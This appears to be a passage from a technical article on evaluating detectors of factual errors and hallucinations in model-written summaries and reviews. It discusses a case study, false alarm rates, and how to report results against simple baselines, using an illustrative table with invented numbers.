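The untrained Qwen3-32B already caught 19 of the 20 errors, so training helped it catch only one more. The drop in false alarms is better evidence that training helped. A smaller model also improved, catching 16 errors instead of 14 while its false alarm rate fell from 34.0% to 23.1%. But an editor using the trained Qwen3-32B would have to check about 272 reviews to find 20 mistakes, while an editor using Claude Opus 4.7 would check about 20 reviews and find 17. Because there are so few genuine errors, the 95% confidence interval for the trained detector's perfect catch rate runs from 83% to 100%. This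 makes its lead in errors caught uncertain, but the difference in false alarms is clear.

In the synthetic test, which used altered reviews from the same conference, the trained detector caught 85% of the hallucinated reviews, and its published accuracy implies a false alarm rate of about 13%. Both rates were higher on unaltered reviews, so neither figure applies to them. The detectors' F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average when the errors were inserted by language models not used in their training. They had therefore learned more than one model's style, although every model followed the same instructions and may have left similar traces.

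This study shows that synthetic errors can be useful for training even when the test scores they produce are unreliable. However, people made the real errors in the study, so it doesn't show that the same training would work for summarizers' mistakes.

### Reporting the results

A useful report gives a separate score for each kind of negative, next to the scores of two very simple baselines. One baseline is the share of the summary's words that occur in the document. The other is the detector itself with the document removed, or a small classifier that reads only the summary. Here is what such a report might look like, with invented numbers:

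| Negatives | Number | AUROC, summary only | AUROC, word overlap | AUROC, detector | Recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mismatches | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 95% |
| Nearest neighbours | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 75% |
| Single edited facts | 500 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 32% |
| Natural errors | 200 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 23% |

The random mismatches are a control. A low score on them would point to a bug or a serious weakness, such as the one that let Guerreiro and colleagues' translation detector accept completely unrelated text. A high score shows little beyond the absence of such problems, since word overlap does equally well. Sinha's detector separated swapped answers perfectly and would have passed this control.

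The detector's lead over word overlap is largest on single edited facts, where it must be using more than shared vocabulary. On natural errors, the summary alone gives an AUROC of 0.62, so part of the detector's 0.74 may come from recognizing a summary's length or which summarizer wrote it. The tester should therefore examine the results for each summarizer separately.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu mark any result that beats their baseline by less than 0.05, and the same rule would work with a baseline that needs no correct answer. But similar scores don't prove that a detector uses the same cue as the baseline. For a more direct check, the tester can keep only the negatives that share at least as large a proportion of their words with the document as a faithful summary does. Word overlap then can't favour the faithful summary, so a detector that still ranks it higher must be using other information.

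The recall column should use one threshold for all rows, chosen using faithful summaries that aren't reused in the test. If the natural errors come from particular models, those faithful summaries should include some by the same models. The table should also break down results by document length. On TRIVIA+, the fine-tuned detector's F1 was 0.725 for source texts under 1,000 characters and 0.504 for those over 5,000, although different hallucination rates could explain some of that drop.

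The report should include the number of examples in each row because the most relevant row is usually the smallest. With 200 natural errors, a recall of 23% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. At the error rate Ding and colleagues measured for GPT-5, a tester would have to check about 3,300 sentences by hand to find 200 errors. A tester who can't check that many can still label fewer and publish the wider margin, while using edited facts to compare detectors in more detail.
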